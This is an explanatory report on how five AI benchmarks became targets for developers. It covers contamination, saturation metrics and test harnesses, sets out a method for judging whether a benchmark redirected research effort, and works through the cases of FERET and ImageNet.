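# How ImageNet, MMLU, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam became targets for AI developers

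## What a benchmark is and how its score becomes a target

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The word comes from land surveying, where it meant a groove cut into a surface as a reference point for measuring heights. This report covers five AI benchmarks. Systems must label photographs in ImageNet, answer multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, repair faults in real software in SWE-bench, solve visual puzzles with an unstated rule in ARC-AGI, and answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam that specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the day. Each benchmark became a target as developers tried to raise their scores on it while building models and featured those scores when they presented the models.

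The effect on research is harder to determine. A benchmark may lead developers to work on a skill they would otherwise have worked on later, less or not at all, or it may measure progress on a skill they were already pursuing for other reasons. Suppose scores on a test of legal reasoning double in a year. If developers had ignored law until the test came out, it changed what they worked on, but if they were already building a product for law firms, it measured work they would have done anyway. Scores would rise the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence for each benchmark.

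### The basic terms

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* They define a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task or ability. In their definition, a community of researchers also typically chooses the benchmark as a shared framework for comparison. A benchmark is therefore partly a convention. MMLU, for example, pairs about 14,000 test questions with one metric, the percentage of correct answers. It serves as a measure of broad knowledge because people in the field agreed to treat it as one.

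A model learns from a training set, and its developers then score it on a test set, which it should not have seen. In the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, entrants trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and had to label 150,000 others. Developers of language models instead choose their own training data, which includes a large part of the public web, so the maker of a language benchmark controls only the test.

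Whether the maker publishes the test questions therefore matters. Anyone can download MMLU, answers included. Other makers keep their questions private. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, marks five of the nine tests in the firm's composite index as private. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that even private questions must be sent to a commercial model to test it, and the company that runs the model can log them.

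Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Truong and colleagues cite a small check in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Training on the test task means training a model on the kind of problem a benchmark contains, without using the benchmark's own questions. For example, a developer might train a model on thousands of repair jobs from other software projects before testing it on SWE-bench. This training may make the model a better programmer, fit it to the format of the test, or do some of both.

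A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the five best models all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

The harness is the software that feeds a model tasks, keeps its memory and runs its tools during a test, and it can decide the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a puzzle game with six levels. On the public leaderboard, which uses the official harness, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the company's own harness, which let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when it grew too long.

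### From internal test to launch table

A score becomes a target in stages, starting with convenience. Developers need to know whether a model is improving while they train it. Benchmarks take little time and money compared with other methods, as Eriksson and colleagues note, so developers may run them regularly throughout development. At this stage, they can use the score to track progress without making it a goal in itself.

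Developers then begin to use the score to make decisions. A team choosing between two datasets or two training methods trains a model with each and keeps whichever gives the higher score. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes this practice for small models. Researchers at the data company audited three public collections of programming tasks and found that nearly a third had tests that accepted a wrong repair. They filtered out such tasks or strengthened their tests, and tried each change in training runs where only the data differed. They counted a change as an improvement if it raised accuracy on tasks held out of training.

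Developers can go a step further and acquire training material that resembles the test. For SWE-bench, this means reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading in which a model earns a reward when its fix works. A developer can write them, buy them or use a public set. Snowflake used a public set called R2E-Gym to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, rose from 47.4% to 62.0%, and to 65.0% when Snowflake also used the cleaned-up data. The combination also raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same form, from 25.0% to 38.3%. These are Snowflake's own figures, for a model much smaller than the ones that lead the rankings. They show that the method can raise a score substantially, but not how much it contributed to any leading model's score.

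The public sees the score in the launch table, the chart of results that a developer publishes with a new model. SWE-bench Verified came out in August 2024 and, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), "became a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". Once several companies report a benchmark, readers may assume that a company that leaves it out scored worse. Customers add to the pressure because, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, companies decide which tools to buy by the same coding scores that the laboratories use for promotion. The pressure can also apply to a composite score. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes the Artificial Analysis index as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

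Once a benchmark score has become a target, developers have reason to spend money on raising it and to present it favorably. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on ARC-AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its headline score on ARC-AGI-3 was 99.9%, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That score depended on a harness adapted to OpenAI's model. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% with its standard harness, according to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

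Truong and colleagues compare the situation to a game in which the maker of a benchmark moves first, by fixing the rule, and the developer responds by adapting a model to it, with attention and investment as the prize. The response may be gaming or real improvement. The comparison is apt, but it omits that developers also choose which games to enter. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's November 2026 launch graphs for GPT-6.2 and remarks that the company had selected the graphs somewhat to flatter its models. None of the five benchmarks discussed here is among the nine, although one of the nine is the Artificial Analysis index, in which a version of Humanity's Last Exam carries a tenth of the weight. A company that already sells coding agents has good reason to feature a coding test. It may then use the score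 at every stage from internal testing to the launch table, but it will have had the goal of building better coding agents before the score became a target.

### The five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Year and makers | A typical task | Number of tasks | Best score at the start | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2009, Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues | Name the main object in a photograph | 150,000 test images in the first contest (2010) | 71.8%, with five guesses per image (2010) | Most new models score near the ceiling, according to Akhtar and colleagues |
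| MMLU | 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Pick one of four answers to an exam question, in one of 57 subjects | About 14,000 test questions | 43.9% (GPT-3) | Artificial Analysis lists even the harder successor, MMLU-Pro, as a legacy test |
| SWE-bench | 2023, Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues | Change a program's code so that a reported fault disappears and the tests pass | 2,294; 500 in the Verified selection | 1.96% (Claude 2) | OpenAI gave up the Verified selection in February 2026 and recommends SWE-bench Pro |
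| ARC-AGI | 2019, François Chollet; new versions in 2025 and 2026 | Infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one; in the third version, work out an unfamiliar game | 1,000 in the first version | About 20% in the first contest (2020); under 1% on the third version | ARC Prize measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the third version |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025, Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Answer a specialist's question, with a short answer that a grader can check | 2,500 | Under 10% | Artificial Analysis moved the full exam to its legacy list and now uses HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions |

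The starting scores come from the benchmark makers' own papers, except those for ImageNet and the first ARC-AGI, which come from their first public contests. Scores can't be compared across rows, because a system that guesses at random gets 25% on MMLU and almost nothing on SWE-bench. GPT-3's starting score on MMLU was about 19 points above chance. The name ARC-AGI also covers two rather different exercises. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", while the third places an AI agent in interactive environments that it must adapt to as it goes.

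### How benchmarks saturate

Most of the tests in the table have lost some or all of their ability to distinguish between the best models, which is common for benchmarks. The host of a podcast by the research institute Epoch AI estimated that most benchmarks are useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the institute's benchmarking team, gave GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, as an example of a durable benchmark. By his estimate, it lasted until the winter of 2025. He attributed this to the expense of making it, since several experts had checked each question and tried answering one another's.

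Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others from the research literature to fill gaps, which gave a sample of 60. The sample includes MMLU, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam, but not ImageNet, because it tests vision.

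Their definition of saturation has two conditions: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and they are approaching the highest score that the benchmark seems to allow. To put a number on this they take the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n, and compute

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE estimates how far two scores might differ by chance, and R compares the actual gap with that estimate. S, the saturation index, approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to SE. For MATH-500, the gap is 1 percentage point, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. For Humanity's Last Exam, where 11.4 points separated the five best models, S is only 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning an index of 0.7 or more.

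That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula, which divides by the square root of n where the textbook formula would divide by n. It therefore treats a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22, which gives chance a larger role. With n itself, the same MATH-500 scores give an index of about 0.14, which is low on the study's own scale. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, and they also tried using n. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band, so the ranking deserves more trust than the figure of 29. The index also doesn't test the second condition, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets 0.99 although its top models score only around 79%, a case the paper calls stagnation.

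Akhtar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in saturation between the 52 benchmarks with public test data and the 8 with private test data. With only eight private benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Private questions can still be useful, since they can prevent a model from memorising the answers even as better models raise the scores.

Akhtar and colleagues state in their abstract that expert curation affects a benchmark's resilience to saturation, but they are more cautious in the body of the paper. Their analysis finds lower saturation among the 24 expert-written benchmarks at comparable ages, and names ARC-AGI as one that has lasted. But the crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample are older on average, and the researchers acknowledge that age remains a confounding factor. ARC-AGI is also a questionable example, because its makers released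 a harder version in 2025 and the study lists both versions under one name.

Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated somewhat more often than those less than two years old (54.5% compared with 42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant on its own. In a regression on all the factors together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built in, because that number, n, is part of the formula.

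After adjusting for age, Akhtar and colleagues found almost no relation between how often a benchmark appeared in developers' reports and how saturated it was (correlation 0.05, p = 0.73). The sample contains few benchmarks that developers neglected, which limits the comparison. Even so, the benchmarks that developers report most often are not reliably the most saturated, and a score at the ceiling, like a rising one, does not show whether developers would have done the same work without the benchmark.

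## How to judge whether a benchmark redirected effort

Whether a benchmark redirected developers' effort or measured a goal they already had depends on what they would have done if nobody had published it. Nobody can observe that alternative history, so the judgement has to rest on indirect evidence. Five steps put the evidence in order:

1. Date the moment when developers began to feature the score.
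2. Establish what they were already building.
3. Find changes in data, methods or staffing that the benchmark explains better than commercial demand does.
4. Check whether the gains also appear on fresh tests, which are new tasks of the same kind that developers could not have prepared for.
5. Ask what would have happened without the benchmark.

The steps resemble a method from validity theory, the part of psychological testing concerned with what can be concluded from a test score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts this method to machine learning. Its version is to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to fit. The paper's formula M ∧ A → I summarizes the reasoning: the measurements M support the inference I only together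 with some assumptions A. If the inference is that a benchmark redirected effort, the rising score is M, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing A.

### Whether benchmarks steer research or follow it

The argument that benchmarks steer research draws on the history of speech recognition in the United States. From the 1950s into the 1980s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave a few elite AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how contests replaced this arrangement after a DARPA programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed them in 1985. Under his plan, the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from unfamiliar recordings would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

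In 1987, a hidden Markov model entered by the company BBN narrowly beat the only other competitor, a Carnegie Mellon University program that relied on hand-written rules. Linguists had derided BBN's statistical method, which dated from the 1960s, as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part, and the contest format spread to other parts of AI. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) also reports that some laboratories joined these evaluations without DARPA money, which suggests that the tests attracted effort even without a grant.

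Koch and Peterson also propose that once a paper's importance depends on beating the best accuracy so far, the safest career choice is to take the leading method and improve it slightly. Their estimates of publication rates from 1993 to 2018 fit this explanation. Work on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, grew very rapidly from 2013, while work on rival methods stayed flat and so became a smaller share of a growing field.

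Benchmarks can also direct effort badly. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that tests presented as measures of general ability misguide the choice of tasks, because their makers often assemble them from whatever is at hand. They cite researcher Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that machine-learning researchers had competed for years to classify the irises and mushrooms in an older collection of datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. The datasets themselves are a likelier cause of that work than demand from botanists.

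Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of the claim in their position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, arguing that benchmarks organise research by favouring people with large computing budgets and projects that can show steady gains. As part of their evidence, they cite the study of 60 benchmarks by Akhtar and colleagues as confirmation that benchmarks steer agendas, but that study measured how saturated the tests were, not what researchers worked on.

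Much of the opposing case comes from the same histories. DARPA chose speech recognition because it had obvious military and commercial uses, so the contest served a goal DARPA already had. Koch and Peterson attribute the rise of deep learning largely to graphics chips, large datasets and the interests of companies that owned both data and computers. They also report that industry and its elite academic partners produce most of the widely used benchmarks. On this reading, a popular benchmark tends to reflect what powerful developers already want, and its scores reflect what new hardware has made possible.

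Methods can also influence tests. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who commit to one type of model also come to judge all models under the conditions that suit it. Using ImageNet as their case, they trace a move toward evaluation with abundant data and computing power. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint on the same history, calls the relation between benchmarking and deep learning symbiotic. If so, the simultaneous rise of a benchmark and a method does not show which helped the other first.

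A benchmark can redirect some people's effort while measuring a goal that others already had. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix's engineers had already been trying to improve Cinematch and had stalled, so for Netflix the contest measured an existing goal. But Orr and Kang report that the contest drew over 50,000 participants from 186 countries, most of whom would presumably have spent the time on something else. For the five benchmarks in this report, the effort of the companies and laboratories that build leading models matters most.

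### Dating the target

Launch posts give the clearest dates, as do model cards, in which developers describe a new model's training, tests and limits. The relevant date is when several developers begin to feature a benchmark score prominently, which can be long after the benchmark's release. Launch documents tend to put this date too late, because a developer may track a score internally for months before it is good enough to show. Developers may also leave out poor scores, so a benchmark's absence from a launch table does not mean that the developer ignored it.

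The choice of start date can determine whether a benchmark appears to have redirected effort. ImageNet has at least three possible start dates: 2009, when the dataset appeared; 2010, when the contest began; and 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat all its rivals by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the shift to deep learning, takes 2013 as the first year of the shift because of AlexNet's result. That may well be right for the shift itself, but a study that starts at a benchmark's most famous result will find most of the change after it. Judging whether the benchmark caused the change also requires knowing what researchers were doing in 2009 and 2010.

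### What developers were already building

Products, research papers, job advertisements and funding announcements from before a benchmark's release show what developers were already working on. A company that was selling a coding assistant before a coding benchmark appeared already had the goal. A lack of such records is weaker evidence that the goal was new, because companies keep unreleased products secret and publish only part of their research.

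Interviews can fill some of these gaps, and those given at the time are more reliable than later recollections, because people who know that a benchmark became famous may remember it as more important to their plans than it was. Benchmark makers also have a reason to overstate their influence, since influence brings citations and funding. Their papers usually justify a new test by arguing that existing tests neglect some skill, but this doesn't show that developers were neglecting it. A company launching a model may overstate a benchmark's influence by crediting a respected one with guiding its work, or understate it by presenting a capability as part of a long-standing plan.

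### Changes that the benchmark explains best

The best evidence that a benchmark redirected effort is a change that closely fits the test but does little for customers. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize in 2009 combined 104 algorithms. Netflix paid the prize but never used the system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The company had also begun streaming films by then, which gave it better information than star ratings. Netflix had commercial reasons to want better recommendations, but only the contest explains why anyone built that particular system.

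When developers train a language model, signs of redirected effort would be thousands of practice questions in a test's exact format, or a team assigned to raise one score. Training datasets are the best record of such changes, followed by papers on methods, because both show what people built. But leading companies disclose little about their training data, so the public record overrepresents universities and smaller firms.

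A benchmark score in a paper is weaker evidence of what the team was trying to achieve. Orr and Kang explain that once a successful model has used a dataset, later teams must use it too if they want to claim a better result. A team with different aims may therefore report the score only to satisfy reviewers.

Popularity is similarly weak evidence that a benchmark redirected effort. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) uses five measures of adoption to compare papers that introduce safety benchmarks for language models with other papers. The benchmark papers did significantly better on two measures, both based on stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the other three showed no significant difference. A star takes one click and shows that someone noticed the benchmark's code, but not that anyone changed what they were working on.

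### Gains on fresh tests

Gains on a benchmark may reflect greater skill or a closer fit to that one test. To find out which, researchers can run the same systems on new tasks. An early example comes from the 1960s, when Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs collected 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 people. Two other researchers had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method of reading hand-printed characters. According to Orr and Kang, the same method reached 19.6% on the Bell Labs data.

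For a benchmark with a record of rising scores, it is more useful to compare gains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers raise their score on the target benchmark from 40 to 70 over two years. On a fresh test of the same kind and difficulty, the older model scores 40 and the newer one scores 55. The share of the gain that carries over is

carry-over = gain on fresh test / gain on target = (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 15 / 30 = 0.5

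Half of the improvement carries over. The other half may come from contamination, practice with the format, or methods that suit only the original tasks.

If the score on the fresh test had also risen to 70, the carry-over would be 1, and the whole gain would reflect a real improvement in the skill. But this would not show whether the benchmark had led developers to pursue that skill or had only measured work they were already doing. A developer that took up coding because of a benchmark, and worked at it without gaming the test, would improve as much on new coding tasks as on the old ones. So would a developer that had been building a coding product all along.

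Low carry-over is slightly stronger evidence that the benchmark influenced developers. It suggests that they put part of their effort into the test rather than the skill. But carry-over can also be low because a model picked up test answers from the web without anyone intending it.

The calculation also works only if the fresh test is comparable to the original. According to an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, when researchers move image classifiers from one dataset to another, the models' ranking stays largely the same but their accuracy changes, even if the datasets are similar. A lower score on new questions may therefore mean only that the questions are harder. Comparing gains on the two tests corrects for a constant difference in difficulty, but not for one that grows as models improve.

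According to the essay, even rankings of language models can mislead, because one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another. The essay's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific material before testing, which researchers have tried on MMLU.

### What would have happened without the benchmark

One way to estimate the missing history is to find a similar skill that no developer featured and see how it progressed over the same years. Suppose there are scores for both skills before and after the benchmark became a target. All the figures here are invented, in points gained per year:

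| Skill | Yearly gain before | Yearly gain after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target skill | 5 | 15 | +10 |
| Comparison skill | 5 | 7 | +2 |

Progress on the comparison skill sped up by 2 points a year, perhaps because models grew larger. Subtracting that general improvement gives the estimated effect of the benchmark:

(15 − 5) − (7 − 5) = 8 points a year

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without the benchmark, the yearly gain on the target skill would also have risen by 2 points, from 5 to 7. The data cannot confirm this assumption, which is often doubtful for a commercially valuable skill. If customers began to pay for the target skill in the same year, demand alone might have raised its yearly gain to 12. The benchmark would then account for only 3 of the 15 points, and the estimate of 8 would wrongly include 5 points caused by demand.

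The subtraction can also understate a benchmark's effect if work on the target skill improves the comparison skill as well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that, across 56 benchmarks, the rankings of models on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed as closely as their rankings on tests of the same capability. This agreement might come from general improvements, which the subtraction is meant to remove, or from one skill helping another. Either way, it is hard to find a comparison skill that developers' work on the target would not affect.

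The estimate can instead be too high if a laboratory moves people from work on the comparison skill to work on the target, because the comparison skill then improves less than it otherwise would have. A very hard benchmark can also show an acceleration when the underlying progress was steady. A model that solves almost no tasks may improve for a year before its score moves, and then the score may climb quickly.

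Where no usable comparison exists, the evidence is mostly testimony. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to embrace deep learning. He argues that deep learning carried a stigma that only striking results on a familiar test could overcome. Wilson is well informed, and his explanation is specific enough to check against papers from the time, but his estimate of the delay is a guess.

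*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) speculates that AI systems may remain poor at learning continually over long periods partly because no strong benchmark tests it. But a skill can also lag because it is difficult, and that difficulty would also discourage people from writing benchmarks for it.

The slow rise of neural machine translation has two possible explanations. Lotfi and colleagues point out that neural approaches existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated for years afterwards. They argue that benchmarks helped to delay the neural approach, because a new method had to compete immediately with rivals that had been tuned for years. But they also say that neural translation won on the benchmarks once computing power, data and training methods had matured, so the delay may have come from these factors, whatever tests people used. Separating the two explanations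 would require a comparison group of researchers who had the same computers and data but did not depend on the benchmarks for funding and publication.

### FERET, a programme meant to redirect research

The US government's Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET) is a useful case because its organisers openly meant to influence research. The Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started it in September 1993 to develop face recognition for security, intelligence and police work. It cost more than $6.5 million, according to *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, an official history from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The money paid for research, a shared collection of photographs and a series of tests.

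Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998) write in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms* that they designed the September 1996 test to advance the state of the art and point to future research, as well as to measure performance. They call the difficulty of doing so the "three bears problem". If a test is too easy, researchers merely tune their existing algorithms, and if it is too hard, the results are too poor to be informative.

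There is little doubt about when FERET became a target, because the programme awarded five research contracts and required the algorithms developed under them to be tested in its evaluations. The first test took place in August 1994.

But the field was already active. Three of the five contracts went to teams led by Alex Pentland at MIT, Joseph Wilder at Rutgers and Christoph von der Malsburg at the University of Southern California (USC), each of whom had used his own collection of face images. The field lacked a common standard. Many papers reported more than 95% accuracy on collections of fewer than 50 people, and few of them used the same images, so nobody could compare the results.

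FERET most clearly influenced which problems researchers could study. Its collection grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, some of whom returned to be photographed more than a year later. NIST credits these repeat sessions with letting researchers study for the first time how a person's appearance changes over a year. Matching such photographs was the hardest task in the 1996 test, and Phillips and colleagues named it as a subject for future work. The benchmark is a better explanation for this change than general demand for face recognition, because no group had the photographs before.

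The scores support a claim of progress, with some reservations. When both photographs of a person came from the same session, the best fully automatic system identified 78% of people in August 1994 and 95% in March 1997, even though the number of known faces had grown from 317 to 1,196. When the photographs came from different dates, MIT's result improved from 39% to 51% between March 1995 and September 1996, but USC's stayed at 57–58% from March 1995 to March 1997.

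The organisers had held back most of the images, but the 1996 test mixed released images with hidden ones, so it was only partly a fresh test. Results also depended on who was in the pictures. When the organisers split the people into six groups, the same algorithms' average accuracy on same-session photographs ranged from 80% to 94%.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without FERET. Scores would also have risen between tests if the groups had been improving for other reasons, so the improvement does not "show directly", as Phillips and colleagues conclude, that the tests made a significant contribution. The organisers were also judging their own programme. The funded teams got the money and the tests together, so we cannot tell from their progress which of the two mattered.

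The groups that took the tests without FERET funding are more informative. One of them, the University of Maryland, entered in September 1996 and returned with a better algorithm in March 1997. This suggests the tests had some appeal even without funding, although a group that volunteers for a face-recognition test is already working on face recognition. There is therefore fairly good evidence that FERET redirected effort within the field, toward larger collections and photographs taken far apart in time, but only weak evidence that the tests brought in researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else.

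## ImageNet: would computer vision have turned to neural networks without it

ImageNet, like FERET, gave researchers both a new test and a large new collection of photographs, but many of them credit it with a much bigger change. Until 2012, most researchers in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, chose the visual patterns a program should look for themselves. By 2014, nearly all entrants in the ImageNet contest were using neural networks, which learn those patterns from labelled examples.

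### The dataset and the contest

Fei-Fei Li began developing the idea for ImageNet in 2006, when most AI researchers were trying to improve algorithms rather than data. In 2007 she met Christiane Fellbaum, one of the creators of WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and places each set under a broader one. Whippets, for example, come under dogs, which come under mammals. Li, then an assistant professor at Princeton, set out to collect photographs for most of the nouns in English, using WordNet as her list of words.

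Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the team collected ImageNet's pictures. They searched for each category's names on several image search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they also tried longer names, such as "whippet dog", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check whether each picture showed the right object. Several people voted on each picture, with more votes for difficult categories. Deciding whether a cat was Burmese, for example, might take five votes, far more than deciding whether a picture showed a cat.

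Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries sorted through more than 160 million candidate images to produce a collection of about 14.2 million photographs in 21,841 categories. Independent checkers examined 80 of the mammal and vehicle categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct.

The team first presented ImageNet in 2009, as a conference poster, and some people doubted its value. Jia Deng, the lead author, later recalled comments such as "If you can't even do one object well, why would you do thousands" (quoted in Dotan and Milli). Programs at the time still struggled with PASCAL VOC, the field's leading contest, which had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010.

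Li proposed a collaboration to the organisers of PASCAL VOC, and the first ImageNet contest ran alongside theirs in 2010 as a minor event. It used 1,000 categories and about 1.46 million images, including test images. The ImageNet team held the contest every year until 2017. They chose the first categories mostly at random, replaced 321 of them in 2011, and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. This brought the number of dog breeds to 120, while PASCAL VOC had a single category for dogs.

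The workers had labelled only one object per photograph, because labelling every object would have cost too much. This created a problem for scoring. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. The organisers therefore let each program give five labels, and counted the photograph as correct if any of the five matched. For N test photographs,

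top-5 error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is 0 if the program's j-th label for photograph i matches the official label, and 1 if it does not. The minimum is 0 as soon as one label is right, so the sum counts the photographs on which all five labels missed. Top-1 error allows only one label and is always at least as high. The organisers found that both measures ranked the entrants in the same order, and from 2012 they used only top-5 error.

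| Year | Winner in classification | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (XRCE) | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | Neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Neural networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Neural network, deeper and wider | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | Neural network, over 100 layers | 3.57% |
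| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Several neural networks combined | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | Neural networks | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 are for entries trained only on the photographs the organisers provided. The 15.3% error often given for AlexNet is from a second version that was also trained on the rest of ImageNet. The runner-up in 2012, a team from the University of Tokyo, had an error of 26.2%, so AlexNet won by 9.8 points with the standard data and by 10.9 points with the extra data.

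The Tokyo team used hand-designed features, and its error was slightly higher than that of the previous year's winner. The new dog breeds may have made the 2012 contest harder, so the older methods may still have been improving. But they had reduced error by only 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and nothing in the results suggests they were about to reduce it by another ten.

### What AlexNet did

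AlexNet is named after Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at Toronto, who built it with another student, Ilya Sutskever, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. The teams that won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011 had written formulas that summarised small patches of an image, for instance by the directions of the edges in them. They then combined the summaries into a long list of numbers and trained a fairly simple classifier on that list. In AlexNet, every stage learned from the labels, rather than just the final classifier.

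A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function. During training, the program compares the network's answer with the correct label, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. AlexNet had about 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton stress in their workshop slides, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), that all its feature extractors started as random noise.

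The first five of AlexNet's eight layers were convolutional, which means they slid small filters across their input and recorded how strongly each position matched each filter's pattern. The first layer had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square. After training, they responded to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. Later layers applied filters to the output of earlier ones, so they could respond to more complex patterns. A convolutional layer uses the same filter weights at every position, so it needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, in which every neuron has a separate weight for every input. After some of the convolutional layers, the network kept only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling. Three fully connected layers then turned the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

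A network of this size would have taken far too long to train on ordinary processors, so Krizhevsky wrote code for graphics processors, which were developed for video games and perform many simple calculations at once. He trained the network on two of them for five to six days. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he put half of the neurons on each chip and let the halves communicate only at certain layers. The team also used a simpler function in the neurons, f(x) = max(0, x), where most earlier networks used a smooth curve. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network with the simpler function reached the same training error six times faster.

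Even 1.2 million photographs were too few for 60 million weights. The network tended to overfit: it memorised the training photographs instead of learning patterns that would help with new ones. One of the team's two main remedies was data augmentation, or creating variations of each photograph. They cut a 224-pixel square from a random position in the 256-pixel original and also used mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also varied the colours, which lowered the top-1 error by more than a percentage point.

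Their other remedy was dropout, a technique Hinton's group had recently developed. Each time the network processed a training image, the program switched off a random half of the neurons in two of the final layers. No neuron could then rely on any other particular neuron, so each had to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of neurons.

The team's paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that a single network had a top-5 error of 18.2%, which would already have won by 8 points. Averaging the answers of five similar networks reduced the error to 16.4%. Adding two networks first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs then available reduced it to 15.3%.

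### From a small contest to a company target

The ImageNet contest attracted little interest at first. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, 11 teams entered in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. After AlexNet's win, 24 entered in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The score therefore became a widely shared target only in 2013, four years after the dataset came out, and it did so because a neural network had succeeded, before the contest had made such networks standard.

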